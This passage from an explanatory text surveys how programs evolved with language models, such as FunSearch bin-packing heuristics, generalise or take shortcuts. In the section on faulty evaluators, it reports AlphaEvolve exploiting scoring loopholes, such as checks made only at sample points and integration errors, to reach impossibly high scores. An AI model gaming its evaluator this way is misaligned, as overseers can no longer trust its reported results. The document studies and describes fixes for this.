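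Easy examples can also help a network find the general method. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a transformer receives the edges of two separate chains and a starting node, and has to name the last node of the starting node's chain. It can write down intermediate nodes, but training rewards only the final answer. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain node by node if enough training examples start near the end. The learned method then also works from starting points much further back. Without such examples, the network's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

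This resembles the early failure of fair-coin rows, which give selection almost nothing to act on. The easy examples lead to different results because solving them requires different things. A network that starts one node from the end of a chain has to take one step forward, and repeating that step solves the longest chains. A cellular automaton can classify a row with 90% 1s without comparing regions, so it can use a method that doesn't work when 0s and 1s are nearly tied.

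## The same failure in programs evolved with language models

Random bit flips work on a rule table because every string of 128 bits is a valid rule, but most random edits to a computer program break it. Since 2023, several research groups have therefore used a language model to make the changes. The rest of the search works much like a genetic algorithm. In each round, the search puts a few of the better programs into a prompt, usually with their scores, and the model writes a new version. A separate program, the evaluator, runs this version on sample problems and scores it.

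FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, made the method widely known in 2023. It evolves a single function of up to about 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite hundreds of lines and needs thousands of model calls where FunSearch used millions. Both systems still select programs by their scores on a sample, so the parts of the earlier search all have counterparts:

| Density classification | Evolved programs |
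|---|---|
| Rule table | Program |
| Input row | Problem instance, such as a list of items to pack |
| Training score | Evaluator's score on the instances used in the search |
| Test score | Score on separately drawn instances |

### Packing items as they arrive

Bin packing is the task of putting items of different sizes into bins of equal capacity, using as few bins as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and the program must place each one permanently without knowing what comes next. Two simple rules written by people work well on many kinds of input. Best Fit puts an item into the fullest bin that still has room for it, and First Fit puts it into the oldest bin that has room for it.

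FunSearch evolved a function that scores every bin with enough space for an item, and the item goes into the highest-scoring bin. One search used 20 training lists of 120 items each, with whole-number sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100, and bins of capacity 150. Another used five training lists of 5,000 items each, with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution (here roughly bell-shaped, with a mean of about 40), and bins of capacity 100.

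The evolved functions did well on further lists of the same kinds. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, measured the excess, the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound (the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin). On a standard set with the first kind of list, the function FS1 had an excess of 5.3%, against 5.81% for Best Fit. On the longest lists with the same item sizes, FS1 had an excess of 2.47% and Best Fit 4.94%. On lists of 5,000 items, FSW, from the Weibull search, had an excess of 0.69%, against 4.14% for Best Fit.

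### Twelve data sets with other item sizes

Sim and colleagues tested whether these gains extended to other kinds of list. They ran five evolved heuristics and five written by people on 6,064 instances from 12 data sets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. They measured the excess, used a second measure that rewards well-filled bins, and counted how often each heuristic matched or beat all the others.

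Best Fit had the lowest average excess and was best or tied for best on 10 of the 12 sets. The evolved heuristics came from FunSearch and from Evolution of Heuristics, a later system that evolves plain-language descriptions together with the code.

| Heuristic | Training sizes | Excess on the 12 sets |
|---|---|---|
| FS1 | Even, 20 to 100 | Second overall, close to Best Fit on most sets |
| FS2 | Even, 20 to 100 | Best on one set, but a poor generalist |
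| EoC | Weibull | Fourth overall, best on the one Weibull set |
| EoH | Weibull | Never best and never worst |
| FSW | Weibull | Worst on every set |

The average excess of FSW was 113.21%, compared with 5.85% for Best Fit. It used more than twice as many bins as the lower bound, although it had been excellent on its own kind of list. The measure of well-filled bins gave much the same picture. (The paper gives eighth place to FS2 in its results and to EoH in its conclusion.)

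Badly chosen constants don't explain the failures. When the team retuned the constants in each program on lists from its original distribution, the average excess over the whole benchmark got at most 2.5% worse or 0.9% better.

They also evolved new lists on which one heuristic beat all the others, 100 for each heuristic except Next Fit, the simplest of the ten, which never won. All the item sizes were between 20 and 100. On the 800 lists evolved for other heuristics, FS2 came within 1% of the best result on 28% of them, the highest share of any heuristic. It generalised well to unusual arrangements of familiar sizes but did poorly when the sizes changed.

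### How FS1 uses the smallest item

FS1 is short enough to follow by hand. Its score depends only on how much space the item would leave in the bin:

| Space left | 0–2 | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–9 | 10–12 | 13–15 | 16–21 | 22 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Herrmann and Pallez (2025) pointed out in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* that most of these scores have no effect. An empty bin is always available, and it scores 0.99 because even the largest item leaves 50 units in it. FS1 therefore never chooses a bin that scores less. It chooses a very tight fit if there is one, and otherwise the first bin that would have at least 22 units left, so it never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units.

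Suppose an item of size 50 arrives and there are three bins to choose from:

| Bin | Space before | Space left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 12 | 0.95 |
| B | 75 | 25 | 0.99 |
| C (empty) | 150 | 100 | 0.99 |

Best Fit chooses A, which wastes the remaining 12 units because no item is smaller than 20. FS1 chooses B, the first of the two bins with the top score. The 25 units left in B can still hold a small item, and A stays open for an item of 55 to 62, which would nearly fill it.

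This choice relies on the absence of small items, which Best Fit does not exploit. It also needs a long list, because waiting for a better fit wastes space in bins that never get their last item. Herrmann and Pallez found that Best Fit was better on average for lists of fewer than 90 items, while FS1 used about 2% fewer bins on lists of 500. Unlike block expansion, which gets worse as the ring grows, FS1 does better on longer lists as long as the item sizes stay the same.

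FS1 uses 25% more bins than necessary when every item has size 10. Best Fit fills each bin with 15 items. FS1 stops at 12, because adding a thirteenth would leave 20 units free and score 0.98, while putting it in an empty bin scores 0.99.

The same table suggests why FS1 still came second in the benchmark. In nine of the twelve sets, a bin holds at least 1,000 units, so gaps of 21 or less are at most about 2% of a bin. Almost every bin scores 0.99 and FS1 takes the first one, so it behaves like First Fit with a slight preference for very tight fits. The regularity it learned hardly matters on those sets, so its good result there probably comes from this fallback.

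FSW relies on a similar regularity, but this is hard to see in its code. The function combines powers of the item size and the remaining space, then subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it. Herrmann and Pallez had to watch its decisions to work out roughly what it does. FSW chooses a bin that the item fills exactly if there is one, otherwise the emptiest used bin that would still have more than about 20 units free, and otherwise a new bin. That threshold does not appear in the code. Only about 8% of items from its Weibull distribution are smaller than 20, so gaps below that size usually go unfilled there too.

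They turned the shared idea into a rule with two adjustable thresholds, which set how tight a fit must be and, failing that, how much space the bin must keep. With the best thresholds, the rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FS1 on the even sizes and 0.12% fewer than FSW on the Weibull sizes. It also beat the evolved heuristics on the other distributions tested, but with new thresholds chosen for each. The idea generalises to lists with many items and few small ones, but any fixed pair of thresholds is as specialised as FS1.

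Whether FS1 is a shortcut depends on what its designers wanted. If they wanted a rule for lists with no item below 20, FS1 correctly uses a fact about the task. But the FunSearch paper presented its result as a better method for online bin packing in general, and for that purpose FS1 is a shortcut because it relies on a property of the sample that other lists lack.

### When the evaluator itself is wrong

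In the packing studies, the evaluator counted the bins correctly, but its weakness was its choice of lists. Evolved programs also exploit loopholes in the scoring. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) reported this "cheating phenomenon" in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, after applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. Some loopholes arose because the set-up included cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. Others arose because the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.

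As an example of the second kind, suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes the check despite breaking the condition. Checking this function at other points would expose the error, but testing more functions at the same points would not.

The first problem the team tried had a similar weakness. The goal was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, for every shift from 0 to 1. The evaluator estimated the overlaps by numerical integration, which computes a function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method to get an impossibly high score. An earlier proof had shown that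 the true maximum is at most 0.411.

Georgiev and colleagues said they would now allow only step functions with bounded values and fixed step widths, which had worked on related problems. For two other groups of problems, they wrote slower evaluators that use exact fractions, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results. For packing shapes without overlap, they set the overlap penalty so high that no locally best arrangement could contain an overlap.

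A surprising score can also be right. In one experiment, the team wanted to confirm which pairs of constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true, and believed they already knew all of them. AlphaEvolve's results indicated that there were more. The researchers had overlooked a consequence of their condition that the polynomial's roots sum to zero. They proposed two new inequalities based on this finding, and another mathematician later proved them.

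### Constructions for every size

For many of the 67 problems, the evolved program didn't need to work on anything else, because the goal was a single object, such as an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Once a reliable check has confirmed the object, the program that found it can be thrown away. Georgiev and colleagues call this "search mode".

Their generaliser mode asks for a program that works at every size, so a shortcut becomes possible again. The evaluator runs each program at many sizes and averages the scores. In one case, the team looked for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in a space where coordinates are whole numbers and arithmetic wraps round at a prime number. AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived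 a formula for the construction's size, with a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, rewrote the proof so that a computer could check it. The proof covers infinitely many primes, which no number of test runs could do.

The team also found that programs generalised better when they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small problem sizes, apparently because this made it look for a pattern. On a textbook puzzle about how far a stack of n blocks can hang over the edge of a table, it reached the correct general form after one or two rounds.

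Scoring at several sizes can still mislead if all the sizes are too small. In another problem, the goal is to find a set of about √p numbers with few different pairwise sums and few different pairwise products, again using arithmetic that wraps round at p. For a set of N numbers, a known construction keeps both counts to about N^1.5. With primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the gain was an artefact of small N and would vanish as N grows.

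The relevant quantity, the logarithm of the logarithm of N, grows extremely slowly. For a prime near a billion, N is about 32,000 and the double logarithm is about 2.3. Doubling that value would require N to exceed 10^46. Testing on a larger ring of cells was enough to expose block expansion, but no computer could run this test at a size where the difference became obvious. The researchers found the explanation by analysing the construction.

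### Agents that write their own test lists

More recent systems let the language model run experiments before it submits a program. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) used the same packing task as FunSearch, with 120 items of sizes 20 to 100. The agents could not see the 100 lists used for scoring, but the task description told them how the lists were made, so they could generate their own.

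One agent began by running Best Fit on 400 lists of its own and measuring where the space went. Bins with less than 20 units left accounted for 58% of the waste. It then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free would still have at the end of a list. Below 20 units, U(L) is simply L. Above 20 it drops quickly to between 7 and 11 and stays there. The agent's rule scores a bin by the waste that an item of size s would save:

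score = U(L) − U(L − s).

If U is taken as 9 for every space above 20, then for the item of size 50 in the earlier example, bin A scores 9 − 12 = −3 and bin B scores 9 − 9 = 0, so the item goes into B. A bin that would keep 5 units scores 9 − 5 = 4 and beats both. The rule favours gaps below 9 and penalises gaps from 9 to 20, which is nearly the pattern in FS1. The agent had measured the regularity directly, and its reasoning is much easier to follow than a list of thresholds.

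This first program cut the excess on the hidden lists from 6.553% to 5.392%. In complete runs with three inexpensive language models, the final programs averaged between 2.9% and 4.1% on a standard set of 20 unseen lists, compared with 5.3% for FS1. The same system without experiments averaged between 5.1% and 5.6%.

Hiding the scored lists guards against overfitting but not against shortcuts. The hidden lists, the unseen lists and the agents' own lists all had items of size 20 to 100. With items of size 10, the rule above would probably waste space in the same way as FS1. An agent could easily generate such lists, but it had no reason to because its score didn't depend on them.

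The second task, scheduling jobs in a workshop, had the same limitation. The final tests used new streams of jobs but the same five combinations of workload and deadlines.

### Evaluators that evolve with the programs

Some evaluators are too slow to run on every program. Simulating a computer network can take hours, and testing real batteries takes days. A search can instead use a faster proxy that predicts the result, but the proxy creates new loopholes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Janus* with a fluorescent protein. They trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein and used its predictions to guide a search. As the search moved away from those variants, the predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

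Their system, Janus, evolves the proxies along with the programs. A language model writes each proxy as a short program with features and equations suited to the task, and Janus fits the proxy's adjustable numbers to results from the real evaluator. Janus favours proxies that identify the best candidates, even if their predictions are less accurate elsewhere. It uses the proxies only to choose which programs to test next, and a program joins the population only after the real evaluator has accepted it.

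On five design tasks, Janus needed on average 59.1% fewer real evaluations than a search without proxies to reach 99% of that search's final improvement. When Liu and colleagues switched off the evolution of proxies on two of the tasks, the final improvement fell by 13% on one and 34% on the other. These figures are fairly rough because they come from three runs per task.

In the coevolution of cellular automata, the inputs changed to expose weak rules, whereas the proxies in Janus change to match a fixed evaluator more closely. Janus therefore protects a search from errors in its proxies, but not from gaps in the evaluator's own tests. If the evaluator ran packing programs only on lists without small items, an accurate proxy would also favour FS1.

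### Long programs that carried over

Evolved programs sometimes generalise well beyond their training data. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that detect false statements. Each program reads the probabilities that a small language model assigns to the words of a short claim and returns a score for how uncertain the model is. The search used claims from one data set, PopQA. The team then tested the programs on new PopQA claims and eight other data sets.

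The best programs beat the strongest existing method by a statistically significant margin on six of the nine sets and tied on one. The prompt asked for at most three features, but Claude models wrote programs with 10 to 30 features, and the best one had 36. These long programs generalised better than the shorter ones from gpt-oss-120b, an open model that kept to the limit.

A program's length was a poor warning sign of overfitting, although a longer program might be expected to fit accidents of its training data more closely. Seleznyov and colleagues compared the number of lines in each program with its accuracy on new PopQA claims. For two of the six models that wrote programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, longer programs were consistently more accurate. For the other four, including the newer Opus 4.6, length and accuracy had no reliable relationship. The comparison is weaker evidence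 about shortcuts, because the test claims came from the same source as the training claims.

A harder test applied the programs to a different task, in which a model withholds the answers it is least sure of. These answers included translations, summaries and solutions to mathematical problems. Many of the programs now did worse than simple existing methods. Several programs from gpt-oss-120b had relied on the position of words in a claim, for instance by giving later words more weight. One measured whether the model's confidence fell from the beginning of a claim to the end. It had been among the top programs on PopQA but had the lowest average score of the 20 methods compared on the new task.
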